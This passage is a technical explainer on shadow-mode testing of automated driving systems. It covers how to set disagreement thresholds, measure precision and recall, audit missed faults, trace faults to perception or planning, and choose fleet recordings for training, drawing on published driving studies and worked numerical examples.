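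A little evidence comes from real cars. In *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task*, Zhang, Chavarriaga and Khaliliardali (2015) tested 22 people in a simulator and 8 in a car. Before each junction, the drivers saw an arrow, and a program used their brain activity to infer whether the arrow pointed where they intended to go. A mismatch is close to a disagreement between a driver and a navigation system. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, also describes an experiment in which researchers could estimate abnormally timed braking from physiological signals before and after it. EEG currently suits a small group of test drivers better than a fleet of customers, because it needs electrodes on or near the head and works best with training data from the same person.

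## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms and misses

Once every sample has a score, the software flags those above a set threshold. In the pedestrian case, a system that brakes half a second late is 2.6 metres from the driver's position after two seconds. A threshold of 2 metres catches this, along with many harmless differences in how early people slow down. A threshold of 5 metres removes most of the harmless flags but misses the late braking.

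Precision is the share of flagged samples that the system really handled poorly. Recall is the share of poorly handled samples that the software flagged. With $TP$ for the number of right flags, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Raising the threshold lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. It usually raises precision, but not always. For example, if the score is distance alone, a higher threshold would drop the late braking for the pedestrian and keep the harmless case in the empty car park.

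### A hundred poor samples in 100,000

Suppose a fleet records 100,000 samples of ten seconds each, about 278 hours of driving, and the system handles 100 of the samples poorly. The developers try two thresholds. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of well-handled samples that the software flags.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
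| Right flags | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Misses | 20 | 40 |
| Precision | about 7% | about 38% |
| False alarms per hour of driving | 3.6 | 0.36 |

At the lenient threshold, the false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies to 99,900 well-handled samples, while the recall of 80 per cent applies to only 100 poorly handled ones. The software is 80 times as likely to flag a poorly handled sample as a well-handled one, but well-handled samples are 999 times as common, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. At the strict threshold, it is 600 times as likely, which is still less than 999, so most flags are still wrong.

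Developers should judge the lenient threshold only by the flags it adds to those from the strict one. It adds 20 correct flags and about 900 false alarms, so only 2 per cent of the extra flags are correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes per sample, finding each additional weakness takes almost four hours. That much work is reasonable if the weakness is a missed pedestrian, but hard to justify if it is a slightly jerky lane change.

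Overall accuracy is no help with this choice. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent of these samples correctly.

### Finding the misses

Reviewers can count false alarms because they look at every flag. Misses are harder to evaluate because they are among the 98,921 samples that the lenient threshold left unflagged, which nobody has a reason to watch. Rahmani and colleagues remark that researchers have often overlooked the need to evaluate how reliable and relevant the identified cases are.

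Suppose reviewers watch 1,000 unflagged samples chosen at random and find no fault. If a share $p$ of all unflagged samples were misses, the probability of this result would be about $(1-p)^{1000}$. It falls to 5 per cent when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the miss rate among the unflagged samples could therefore still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or roughly 300 misses. With 80 correct flags, recall could be as low as 21 per cent. The example contains only 20 misses, and the reviewers had an 82 per cent chance of finding none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would need to watch almost 14,000 samples, or 38 hours of recordings.

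A stratified audit uses the reviewers' time better. Developers divide the unflagged samples into groups and review a larger share of the groups where they expect misses, such as samples that scored just below the threshold, or drives at night and in heavy rain. Each miss that they find then counts for all the samples it represents:

$$\hat M=\sum_g N_g\,\frac{m_g}{n_g}$$

Here $\hat M$ is the estimated number of misses, $N_g$ is the number of unflagged samples in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number reviewed, and $m_g$ is the number of misses among those reviewed. Suppose 4,000 samples scored just below the threshold, and reviewers watch 1,000 of them and find 4 misses, so the estimate for this group is 16. They also watch 1,000 of the other 94,921 samples and find none, so the estimate for the whole set is also 16. This is close to the true number, 20, but the larger group could still contain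 up to about 280 misses. Finding one miss there would have added 95 to the estimate. Stratifying works well if the misses are where the developers expect them, but it gives little information about the other samples.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one in a hundred harmless samples as a fault, they will report about ten false misses in a random 1,000, which alone will raise the estimate for the whole set to almost 1,000. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement among people who labeled emergency-braking data for the carmaker Li Auto. The annotators had different tolerances for risk, and many labels close to the moment of braking were ambiguous. The team stopped treating about 70,000 of roughly a million labeled samples as trusted examples because a first model could not reproduce their labels. In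 an audit, a second reviewer should at least check every miss that the first one reports.

Developers can also insert known faults into recordings. They replay a drive in which both the driver and the system braked for a pedestrian, but delete her from the system's object list so that the system plans to hold its speed. If the software flags 40 of 50 such recordings, its recall for this fault is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 to 90 per cent. Developers can get this estimate without searching through uneventful driving. They can also delay the pedestrian's detection by 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second to find out how long the delay must be before the software flags it.

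Seeded faults include only the kinds of fault that engineers think of, and they're often cleaner than natural ones. A deleted pedestrian is gone completely, whereas a real detector may lose a pedestrian for a few frames and then find her again. Seeding therefore measures recall only for the kinds of fault that were seeded, and a random audit is still necessary for the others.

### Arguing Machines

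*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Jenik and Reimer, 2017) was an early attempt to measure such error rates on real roads. It compared the steering of two automated systems, Tesla's first-generation Autopilot and a neural network that computed a steering angle from camera images. The data came from 16 Tesla cars and covered 420 hours of driving with Autopilot in control, with 6,500 disengagements, some initiated by the driver and some by Autopilot.

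The network received the differences between video frames from the last second, which worked better than single images. Because most driving is straight ahead, the researchers selected about 100,000 training frames in which steering angles between −10 and 10 degrees were equally common.

To compare the two steering angles, they limited both to this range, divided them by 10, and summed the differences over one second (30 video frames). The software classified the moment as challenging if the sum exceeded a threshold. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to a steady difference of about 3.3 degrees.

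In this experiment, the disagreement is between machines, and the human driver's disengagements serve as the labels. Fridman and colleagues assumed that every disengagement marked a situation that a person could handle better. They counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the one second after it as a disengagement period. A false accept is a flag outside such a period, and a false reject is a moment inside one without a flag. They plotted how the two rates change with the threshold, but gave a figure only for their mean, which was 9.6 per cent at the best threshold. Subtracting this from 100 per cent gives the paper's headline accuracy of 90.4 per cent.

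That figure applies to a test in which half the moments came from disengagement periods. On the road, the 6,500 six-second disengagement periods make up at most 11 of the 420 hours, or 2.6 per cent. If both error rates were 9.6 per cent, precision would be 90 per cent in the balanced test but about 20 per cent on the road. In a later version of *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) wrote that the system predicted 90.4 per cent of the disengagements that human annotators had labeled as challenging. This sounds like recall, but the experiment measured accuracy over moments both inside and outside disengagement periods, and its description includes no labeling by annotators.

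The network also learned to steer from Autopilot's driving, so it may have copied some of Autopilot's weaknesses, and the two would then agree when both were wrong. Many disengagements have nothing to do with a difficult road, such as when a driver takes the wheel to leave the motorway. If the driver started to turn the wheel before Autopilot switched off, some of the measured disagreement may have been between the network and the driver. The researchers also ran the comparison live in a car with a delay of under 200 milliseconds, which showed that it was fast enough to use but provided no further error rates.

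### How much of the signal is the driver's own action

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much predicting a takeover depends on the driver's first movements. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers from 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people in cars with driver assistance. A model had to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver would take over within the next three. The researchers scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of samples that are positive, meaning the driver took over within those three seconds.

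Given the driver's pedal and steering inputs, a model built from decision trees scored 0.478, compared with 0.120 for guessing. The researchers then withheld those inputs and ended each positive sample at least one second before the driver acted. The score fell to 0.056, barely above the 0.035 for guessing. Adding video, data on the driver's posture or observation periods of up to a minute made little difference. With one false alarm allowed per hour, the best model detected 28 per cent of takeovers with the driver's inputs, and no model detected more than 2 per cent without them.

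This supports the idea behind shadow mode, because the driver's reaction contained information that the models could not get from the other signals. But drivers often take over for reasons that only they know and no camera could predict, so the experiment can't show that a program without access to the driver would miss the system's real weaknesses. The experiment also suggests that the 100,000-sample example is optimistic in assuming that the strict threshold reaches 60 per cent recall with about one false alarm every three hours.

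The driving model in openpilot predicts its own disengagements, and Wang and colleagues recovered these predictions from the logs of some of the drives. The predictions scored 0.293, while the decision trees scored 0.771 on the same recordings. Only five drives in the test set had these predictions, so the exact gap is uncertain. The gap is still a reason not to rely only on a system's own predictions to choose which of its recordings to review.

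In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, then used software rules and manual review to exclude turns, intentional lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38 per cent, in which the driver was continuing in a lane or following another car. A developer who flagged every takeover would have had to discard most of the flags. The share to discard depends on what the system is meant to do. The assistance systems in this study could not stop at red lights, but a developer of a system that is meant to do so would want to keep those cases.

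Wang and Zhou also measured a form of disagreement. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 recordings of drivers who had just taken over behind another car. For moments before a takeover, they calculated how the car would have moved if this model had controlled it for the previous second. They then compared the actual "looming", which is the closing speed divided by the gap, with the looming under the model. A car closing at 5 m/s on another 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.10 per second. If the model would have reduced that to 0.08, the excess looming is 0.02 per second.

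The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher for each 0.01 of excess, so they were about 44 per cent higher at an excess of 0.02. The analysis covered 1,887 approaches, of which 308 ended in a takeover. However, the excess added little to a prediction that already used the closing speed, the looming and its rate of change. Including it raised the probability of ranking a randomly chosen moment before a takeover above another moment only from 0.756 to 0.765.

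That is weak support for adding disagreement with a computed driver to ordinary criticality measures. A real driver may be a better reference, because the computed driver's only inputs were the speeds and the gap, while a real driver can also see a brake light two cars ahead.

A criticality measure may lack data on the object that matters. In the same study, Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, including 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on another vehicle. In 97 of those 323, the other vehicle was visible in the video but absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded data.

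### Very high precision with unknown recall

Li Auto's precision is by far the highest published in these studies. For the first 10 million kilometres, Wang and colleagues ran the company's emergency-braking model in shadow mode. Reviewers checked every moment when the model would have braked, and a team of experts checked their verdicts. There were more than 100 valid triggers for each false one, so precision was above 99 per cent.

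The company reported this figure itself and did not publish the number of triggers. The reviewers looked only at triggers, so nobody counted the dangerous moments when the model would not have braked. The model's task is also narrower than finding every poor decision, because it looks for imminent collisions and does not compare its decisions with the driver's. A model that triggered only when a crash was seconds away could have high precision and still miss most of a system's weaknesses.

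The Li Auto experiments show that developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by improving the score the threshold is applied to. In simulation, a model trained only on labeled data scored 47.9 out of 100 for avoiding or softening collisions and 92.7 for not braking unnecessarily. With a better way of learning from unlabeled driving, the scores rose to 67.8 and 97.7. Moving either model's threshold would not have improved both scores.

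None of these studies reports both precision and recall for a human driver compared with a complete automated system in shadow mode. A developer who wants those numbers has to measure them on the relevant fleet, with audits like those described above.

### Thresholds for each type of road

A difference in steering that is alarming on a straight motorway may be normal on a winding road. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines moments when production lane-keeping systems gave no warning. Drivers' steering response appeared to be four to five times as high after these moments as after comparison moments. But the driver was already in control in 78 per cent of the no-warning moments, and most of the strong steering was ordinary cornering. A single threshold for steering force would therefore flag many bends.

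Developers can set a separate threshold for each type of road by looking at the flags that only just exceed it. If 10 of the 100 flags closest to the threshold are right in town but only 2 of 100 are right on motorways, they should lower the threshold in town and raise it on motorways. They can then find more weaknesses with the same number of reviews. They can accept lower precision on types of road where a weakness would be more dangerous. They should not adjust the thresholds to get the same number of flags from every type of road, because the system may really be worse in town.

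Too many categories are also a problem. If a developer separates roads by type, weather and time of day, some groups will contain only a handful of correct flags, and their thresholds will depend mostly on chance.

### Requiring a minimum duration

Sensor noise often produces a large difference for a single frame. Requiring the difference to last for several frames can filter out this noise, but it may also filter out a short real failure. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency brake that activates only when a hazard appears in consecutive sensor scans. In simulations with objects crossing the car's path, it braked in 1.1 per cent of 71,497 harmless cases and failed to brake in 24 per cent of 34,663 avoidable collisions.

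The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent when a vehicle ahead brakes, based on 4 false alarms in 18 harmless cases, which it calls a thin sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 48 per cent.

A shadow-mode program can wait longer than an emergency brake, because the ring buffer still holds the earlier seconds. How long a difference should have to last before it counts depends on what the software compares. When the system brakes half a second after the driver, their brake commands differ for only half a second, so software that requires a full second would miss the case. Their positions differ for much longer, so software that compares positions would still catch the case with the same minimum.

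If the score hovers around the threshold, one situation can produce a series of flags. Developers can prevent this by using two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. For example, a flag starts when the difference exceeds 3 m/s² and ends only when it falls below 2 m/s². *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests this technique in a monitor meant to catch failed decisions in advance. Hysteresis mainly made each flag last longer. A separate change, which let the monitor abstain, reduced false triggers from 1.5 to 0.3 per minute.

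Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of flags, because neighbouring flags merge into one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that if every frame exceeds the threshold, a whole scene counts as a single alarm. Developers who compare two programs by false alarms per hour should therefore also count the flagged seconds.

### A fixed number of reviews

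Even the strict threshold in the example would produce too many false alarms to review in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, there would be about 36,000 false alarms daily. The developers can instead decide how many samples they can review and take those with the highest scores, so that the threshold adjusts to the workload.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) applies the same principle to live driving. A model predicts failures of a driving network two seconds ahead, and a human takes over in the scenes where failure is most likely. The researchers plotted the reduction in failures against the share of time the human had to drive. A shadow-mode team could similarly plot weaknesses found against samples reviewed to see when further reviews stop being worthwhile.

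The order of review strongly affects how many weaknesses the team finds. Suppose the team in the example can review 160 samples. The strict threshold produces about that many flags, and 60 of them identify real weaknesses. If the team instead reviewed a random 160 of the 1,079 flags from the lenient threshold, it would find about 12 weaknesses.

Part of the review budget should go to random unflagged samples, even though most of those reviews will find nothing. Otherwise the team learns only about weaknesses that its current score already ranks highly. A fixed budget also fixes the number of flags, so the team cannot use that number to tell whether the system is getting better or worse.

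### Recalibrating after a software release

A new release changes the system's decisions, so the scores change even where the roads and traffic stay the same. If the new planner brakes more gently, it may differ slightly more from most drivers in every traffic queue, and the old threshold will then produce many false alarms. Before the release, developers can replay a fixed set of reviewed recordings through the new software and choose a new threshold. They also have to review some of the labels again, because the new version may do well on a sample that the old one handled poorly.

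Recalibration can add false alarms. In *Gating Before Commitment*, lowering the revised monitor's threshold to 0.35 raised the number of false triggers in about six minutes of ordinary driving from zero to two. That is 20 an hour, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 74. A team that recalibrates therefore needs many hours of uneventful recordings as well as its difficult ones.

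The threshold also needs testing on recordings that were not used to choose it, preferably from different drivers. Wang and Zhou kept the drivers in their training and test data separate because a model can otherwise score better by fitting how a particular person brakes.

Precision can fall after a release because the driving system has improved. Suppose the new version handles only 25 of the 100,000 samples poorly, down from 100, and the strict threshold still flags 60 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. There are now 15 correct flags and the same 100 false alarms, so precision drops from 38 to 13 per cent, although the flagging software is as good as before. Developers who raised the threshold to restore the old precision would miss more of the remaining weaknesses.

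## Finding the cause of a flag and using the sample

After a flag, a reviewer has to decide whether the system's decision was acceptable, and an engineer who wants to correct a bad decision has to find which part of the system caused it. Quick checks for clock errors and wrong turns come first, because either can produce a large disagreement even when the driver and the system both drive well.

### The order of the review

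The reviewer first checks that the clocks for the deceleration and camera data are synchronized. When the driver brakes, the measured deceleration should rise at the same moment as the camera images start to show the car slowing. If the two are 0.3 seconds apart, the reviewer corrects the offset and recomputes the disagreement, which may remove a flag for slightly late braking.

The next possible cause is a difference in route. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems were the largest group, at 35.8 per cent, and in one of them the system failed to make a right turn on its route. A reviewer should therefore discard a flag caused by a difference in route only if the driver was the one who left the planned route.

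The reviewer then judges the driver's action, since the driver may have been late, distracted or looking for a parking space. Su reports that an engineer, Wang Haowei, proposed a shortcut based on how much the driver's action differs from the system's. Under this rule, a large difference means the driver has probably made a mistake, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, while the system should learn from the driver if the difference is small. The rule works for the pedal mistake, but it fails when the system holds 50 km/h towards a pedestrian and the driver brakes, because the difference is large and the driver is right.

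The reviewer must judge the system's plan separately, because a driver's mistake doesn't make the plan acceptable. The reviewer checks whether the plan would have kept the car clear of everything shown in the rest of the recording, while obeying the law and without braking harder than necessary. Ideally, the person judging the plan has not seen what the driver did.

An engineer feeds the stored sensor data through the same software version that ran in the car. If the replayed plan differs from the logged one, the cause may lie outside the algorithms. For example, an overloaded processor in the car may have dropped camera frames that the laboratory computer has time to process.

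If the plan is the same, the engineer can continue the scene in simulation, as after a takeover. Recorded road users can't react to the new plan, but if behaviour models control everyone from the start, the cyclist who caused the trouble may never ride into the road. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by switching the road user responsible between the recorded path and a behaviour model, with the switch tied to the moment when the unusual behaviour began.

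### Replacing one part's output at a time

Many companies look for the cause by reading the logs backwards, according to Su. After an unexpected emergency stop, engineers check whether perception reported an obstacle. If it did and the road was clear, perception was at fault. If perception was correct but the system expected someone beside the car to cut in and they didn't, the fault was in prediction.

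The engineer can test this reasoning by substitution. They replace one part's output with corrected data, rerun the rest of the system and check whether the disagreement disappears.

Take the late-braking case again, in which the pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead and the system plans to brake half a second after the driver, too late to stop short of her. The clocks agree, both sides are driving straight on, and she keeps walking, so the driver was right to brake. The replay reproduces the delay, and the engineer then makes these runs:

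| What the engineer replaces | Delay behind the driver |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 s |
| The predicted paths of all listed objects, with their real later paths | 0.5 s |
| The whole object list, with hand-labeled positions and speeds | 0.1 s |
| Only the raw detections, with an unbroken series | 0.1 s |

Correct predictions don't help, because the pedestrian is missing from the object list for the first 0.4 seconds and so has no predicted path. With a correct list, the unchanged planner brakes after 0.1 seconds and stops about 1.5 metres short of her, so the fault is in perception. The last run shows that the detector lost her in every second or third frame while the parked car hid her legs. After each gap, the tracking software restarted the count it must complete before accepting her as a real object. An engineer could improve the detector, change the counting rule or do both.

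If $D_0$ is the disagreement in the plain replay and $D_P$ is what remains with corrected perception, the share that perception explains is

$$\frac{D_0-D_P}{D_0}=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.5}=80\%$$

The share can mislead when two parts are at fault. Suppose the prediction part also wrongly forecast, for the same 0.4 seconds, that she would wait beside the parked car. Correcting either part alone would leave the whole delay in place, so each part's share would be zero. Engineers therefore also need to test corrections in combination, which takes eight runs for three parts.

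The corrected data must include only what the sensors could have detected at each moment. A person who has watched the whole recording may label the pedestrian a second before she is visible to any camera. The planner then brakes early, and the engineer blames the detector for missing someone who was out of sight. Perfect data can also hide a planner's oversensitivity to ordinary measurement noise, so the run is worth repeating with small errors added to the labels.

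Shadow mode reveals little about control because the system's commands don't move the vehicle. Su reports that companies infer a decision from the trajectory while the control software is idle, and so mistake control faults for decision faults. Recording the plan itself avoids this confusion. To test control, engineers can send the plan to a vehicle model or have a vehicle follow it on a test track.

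Substitution is harder with a single network. In Ren and colleagues' model, one shared representation of the surroundings feeds separate outputs for object detection, motion prediction, mapping and planning. The planning output doesn't use the object list, so correcting the list would not change the plan. An engineer can alter the input instead, for example by rendering the scene without the parked car, but then has to show that the network isn't reacting to flaws in the artificial image.

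### Finding where to look without labels

Labeling every flagged sample by hand takes a lot of work, but software can suggest where the fault began. In *Failing to Learn* (2017), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues look for objects that a detector finds in one image but not in a very similar one. The second image can be the next video frame, where a tracker estimates the object's position, or the view from a neighbouring camera. A classifier then separates real misses from tracking errors.

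On KITTI, a public driving dataset, their method reached an average precision of 0.94 with the best of three detectors, compared with 0.87 for counting every inconsistency as a miss. They tested it only on cars. It would suit the pedestrian in the example, who flickers in and out of the object list, but it can't find someone the detector misses in every frame and from both cameras.

Zhou and colleagues look for unusual behaviour by other road users. They train a model on the situations that the driving system has already met, and use it to generate likely positions for each road user a moment later. If the real position is very improbable, they treat the behaviour as new to the system. They take the earliest such moment before a takeover as the start of its cause. If they find none, they call the takeover casual and discard it.

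This rule could discard perception failures. The method uses the positions of observed road users. If the detector misses a stationary lorry and the supervisor takes over, no observed road user has behaved unusually, so the rule would class the takeover as casual even though the system failed. Developers should check perception before they use such a filter.

### From single samples to triggering conditions

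Late braking for pedestrians can have several causes, such as parked cars, low sun or a planner that leaves too little margin. Grouping samples by what the car did mixes these causes, so engineers should group them by the faulty part and the condition that exposed the fault. The pedestrian sample belongs with others in which a detector lost a person whose legs were hidden, even if the car braked in time in some of them.

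A condition that is common among flags may just be common on the road. If 90 per cent of the flags come from daylight, that may be because people mostly drive by day. Suppose the detector is late for 12 of 200 pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and for 3 of 600 in open view. The rates are 6 and 0.5 per cent, so a late detection is 12 times as likely when the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. To calculate these rates, the engineer needs samples that the system handled well, which is another reason for a fleet to store some unflagged driving. A simulation that changes only how much of the pedestrian is visible can then test whether the parked car is the triggering condition.

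Zhou and colleagues sorted 2,843 takeovers from test drives in Beijing and Guangzhou into four classes. One class covers cyclists and pedestrians who rush across the road, and they reproduced 100 such cases in a simulator with different positions and speeds. The class describes what happened on the road but does not establish which part of the system failed.

Once engineers have described a condition, they can search old recordings for more examples. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a simulated-driving challenge, used three kinds of search to find clips that resembled the model's failures. One compared the car's movements and the distribution of objects around it. Another used a vision-language model to write descriptions and tags for each scene. The third used a driving network to turn each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looked for scenes with similar lists. The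 searches also looked for scenes missing from the existing data. Together, they selected 1,400 clips from a labeled set of about 10,000.

Scenes that look alike may not cause the same failure, so someone has to replay them to see which ones the system handles poorly. The scenes it handles well are also useful for training, because a detector trained only on the failures may start to report pedestrians behind parked cars when nobody is there.

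### Training data and regression tests

Developers can use a confirmed sample to train the next version or to test it, but they should not use the same sample for both. They also need to keep neighbouring seconds of a drive in the same training or test set, because a network trained on one second will recognise the next.

A regression test checks that a new version handles a situation an earlier version got wrong. For the pedestrian, one test could require the whole system to stop before reaching her, and another could require the detector to report her within 0.2 seconds of half her body becoming visible. A test that required the system to brake exactly as the driver did would fail a version that braked more gently but sooner. The set also needs counterexamples, such as a person who waits beside a parked car while the vehicle passes safely.

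For training, the right answer depends on the cause. The pedestrian sample needs a box around her in each frame, since that is what the detector got wrong, and the driver's path adds little. Even when the planner is at fault, the path may be a poor target. Besides copying the driver's mistakes, the network can learn the wrong action when the driver knew something that the sensors did not record. A network that minimises the average squared error learns the average action for each input:

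$$\hat a(x)=\mathbb E[h\mid x]$$

Here $x$ is the recorded scene and $h$ is the driver's acceleration. Suppose that in 10 of 100 similar scenes the driver brakes at 4 m/s² for something out of the cameras' view, and in the other 90 doesn't brake. The network can't distinguish the two groups, so it learns to brake at the average, 0.4 m/s², in all 100 scenes, which doesn't match what the driver did in any of them.

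Another problem with the supervisor's corrections after a takeover is that they begin only after the system has gone wrong. Ren and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each recorded correction earlier by up to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. Suppose a supervisor waits one second before braking at 3.7 m/s² and stops just in front of a pedestrian. If the same braking began one second earlier, the car would stop about 14 metres short of the pedestrian.

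Shifting a correction earlier does not always improve it, and some of the shifted paths left the drivable road. The researchers therefore trained a second network to score the shifted paths alongside variations of the system's own plans. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when another path scored clearly higher.

In a test on 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, the original model succeeded in 70.9 per cent. Training it to imitate the recorded paths raised this to 75.3 per cent, and training it on the adjusted paths raised it to 81.6 per cent. In one scene, the original model braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model began braking earlier, reached 3.8 m/s² and stopped.

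Plain imitation did slightly worse than the original model when another car cut in or when the car had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic. Judging by the rates, the differences were only about five scenes and one scene respectively, so they may be due to chance. The gain from the adjusted paths is much larger, although other road users in the simulation followed their recorded paths and could not react. When the researchers replaced 78 per cent of the targets before takeovers instead of 34 per cent, the success rate fell by two percentage points.

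Developers can also train the network on several good paths for each scene. *CLOVER* (2026) generates a pool of alternative paths and trains on up to eight of them. It adds the human driver's path if the selected paths don't already cover it, and uses only the human path if there is no valid alternative. This way, the network can learn from a driver who overtakes a cyclist without learning that waiting is wrong.

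### How fleets collect the samples

Besides filtering its recordings, a car can save bandwidth by uploading in two stages. It first sends a summary with the driver's and the system's decisions, the object list and a few images. If the developers want more, they request the full recording before the car overwrites it. A quota for each trigger prevents a faulty trigger from using all the bandwidth.

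Tesla's process is the best known. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop called the data engine. Tesla trains a network, runs it in shadow mode in customers' cars and uses triggers to detect the network's inaccuracies. Software labels the returned data, and engineers add new tests, retrain the network and put it back into shadow mode.

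Tesla has disclosed the outline of this loop and the number of triggers. The accounts by Su and by Ullrich and colleagues contain no figures for how many uploads revealed real weaknesses or how much they improved the driving, so the loop's effectiveness remains unproven. Ullrich and colleagues add that the step from silent testing to operation needs a safety argument, and that Tesla provides no further information on it.

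In the study by Ren and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the carmaker Changan, each car automatically saves the sensor data, the model's plans and the driver's correction from 30 seconds before a takeover to 30 seconds after it. After removing damaged recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours. They document the data collection and an improvement in simulation, but don't report a road test of the retrained model. The trigger is a driver taking over from a system that is already driving, so the study also doesn't show how useful shadow mode would be in the same cars.

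Recordings also raise privacy problems because they contain faces and number plates, and a series of samples from one car can reveal where its owner lives. Drivers can consent to this. Wang and colleagues, for example, obtained contributors' permission to use shared recordings for their BATON benchmark. But the pedestrians in a recording have not agreed to be in it. Blurring their faces protects them but may hide where they are looking, which helps to predict whether they will step into the road. Developers can often keep only the positions and speeds of everyone in the scene, which is enough to test a planner but not a detector.

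### The case against shadow mode

Su argues that the industry has "mythologized" shadow mode. Some carmakers that had claimed to use it later said their collected data had "not been activated". Su says this was partly because few companies could turn real recordings into simulated roads, and the data lost much of their value without that ability.

Another objection was cost. Many production cars at the time used a Mobileye chip that did not let carmakers run their own software, so a shadow system needed a second chip, which was too expensive for a whole fleet. Cost has become less of an obstacle in cars that already run the developer's own network, as those of Ren and colleagues do. A remaining difficulty is that cheaper cars may carry different sensors from the robotaxi that a company hopes to build, and a recording without laser scans can't train a detector that depends on them.

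The article relies on conversations with managers and engineers and does not give the share of samples that were useful. It is good evidence that companies had trouble using what they collected, but weaker evidence that the method fails. Su concludes that shadow mode will become valuable once developers have largely solved perception. Until then, the substitution test can at least separate perception failures from decision errors.

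### Research on what to record

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, class shadow mode as an error-based trigger, alongside triggers based on fixed rules and on the content of a scene. All of these judge a sample in isolation, so a car would send the five-hundredth half-hidden pedestrian as readily as the first. The researchers propose giving each new sample a value that depends on what the fleet has already collected:

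$$\psi=\mathcal V(\hat\theta,\theta^\ast,z)$$

Here $z$ describes the new sample, $\hat\theta$ summarises the existing collection and $\theta^\ast$ describes the collection that the developers want. The car saves the sample if adding it would bring the collection closer to that target. The paper presents this design but does not test it on driver disagreement.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimate when further samples of one kind stop being useful. They divide recordings into groups and model the gain in driving score from adding $n$ samples from group $i$ as

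$$\Delta U_i(n)=a_i\left(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the largest possible gain and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly it levels off. With $a_i=2$ points and $\tau_i=300$, the first 300 samples add about 1.3 points and the next 300 add less than half a point. The method always takes the next sample from the group with the largest expected gain, and it outperformed other ways of selecting data with up to 80 per cent less of it. Within each group, it starts with clips on which the current model already scores well. Shadow mode does roughly the reverse, so the result is a reason to test whether the hardest samples really are the best ones to train on.

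*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write triggers from requests such as "persons in front of the recording car". Restricting the model to a small formal language made the triggers faster and much more consistent when the model wrote them twice. But these triggers found only 66 per cent of the wanted images, compared with 76 per cent for triggers in ordinary code. The test used 35 images, so the gap is uncertain.

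None of these three 2026 studies tests driver disagreement as a trigger. *ActiveAD* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because it chose which recorded scenes to label partly by the distance between the model's plan and the human driver's path. The table compares models trained on 30 per cent of the data with one trained on all of it. Except in the random selection, the first third of the chosen scenes covered a variety of weather, light and manoeuvres, and the criteria below determined the rest.

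| How they chose the scenes | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.78 m | 0.37% |
| Distance from the driver | 0.70 m | 0.35% |
| Distance and closeness to other road users | 0.73 m | 0.26% |
| Distance, closeness and uncertainty about others | 0.68 m | 0.21% |
| All the data | 0.70 m | 0.25% |

Selecting data by disagreement alone brought the model closer to human paths, as expected, because the same quantity was used to select the data and to score the model. It barely changed the collision rate, which fell clearly only when the researchers also considered the risk to other road users in their selection. This supports combining disagreement with a measure of danger. However, they selected from data that had already been collected and scored the plans in open loop, so the experiment doesn't show how the trigger would perform in a car.

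A carmaker could compare several triggers, including one that saves samples at random, by giving each the same upload quota in the same cars. Reviewers who didn't know which trigger had saved a sample would then count the confirmed weaknesses per gigabyte.

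## Judging what the flags say about the system's safety

Suppose the system's decisions match the drivers' in more than 99 per cent of samples and reviewers confirm only a few flags. How much this says about safety depends on how well the drivers drove. With $h$ for the driver's action, $s$ for the system's decision and $A$ for the set of acceptable actions, the system's error cannot exceed its distance from the driver plus the driver's own error:

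$$d(s,A)\le d(h,s)+d(h,A)$$

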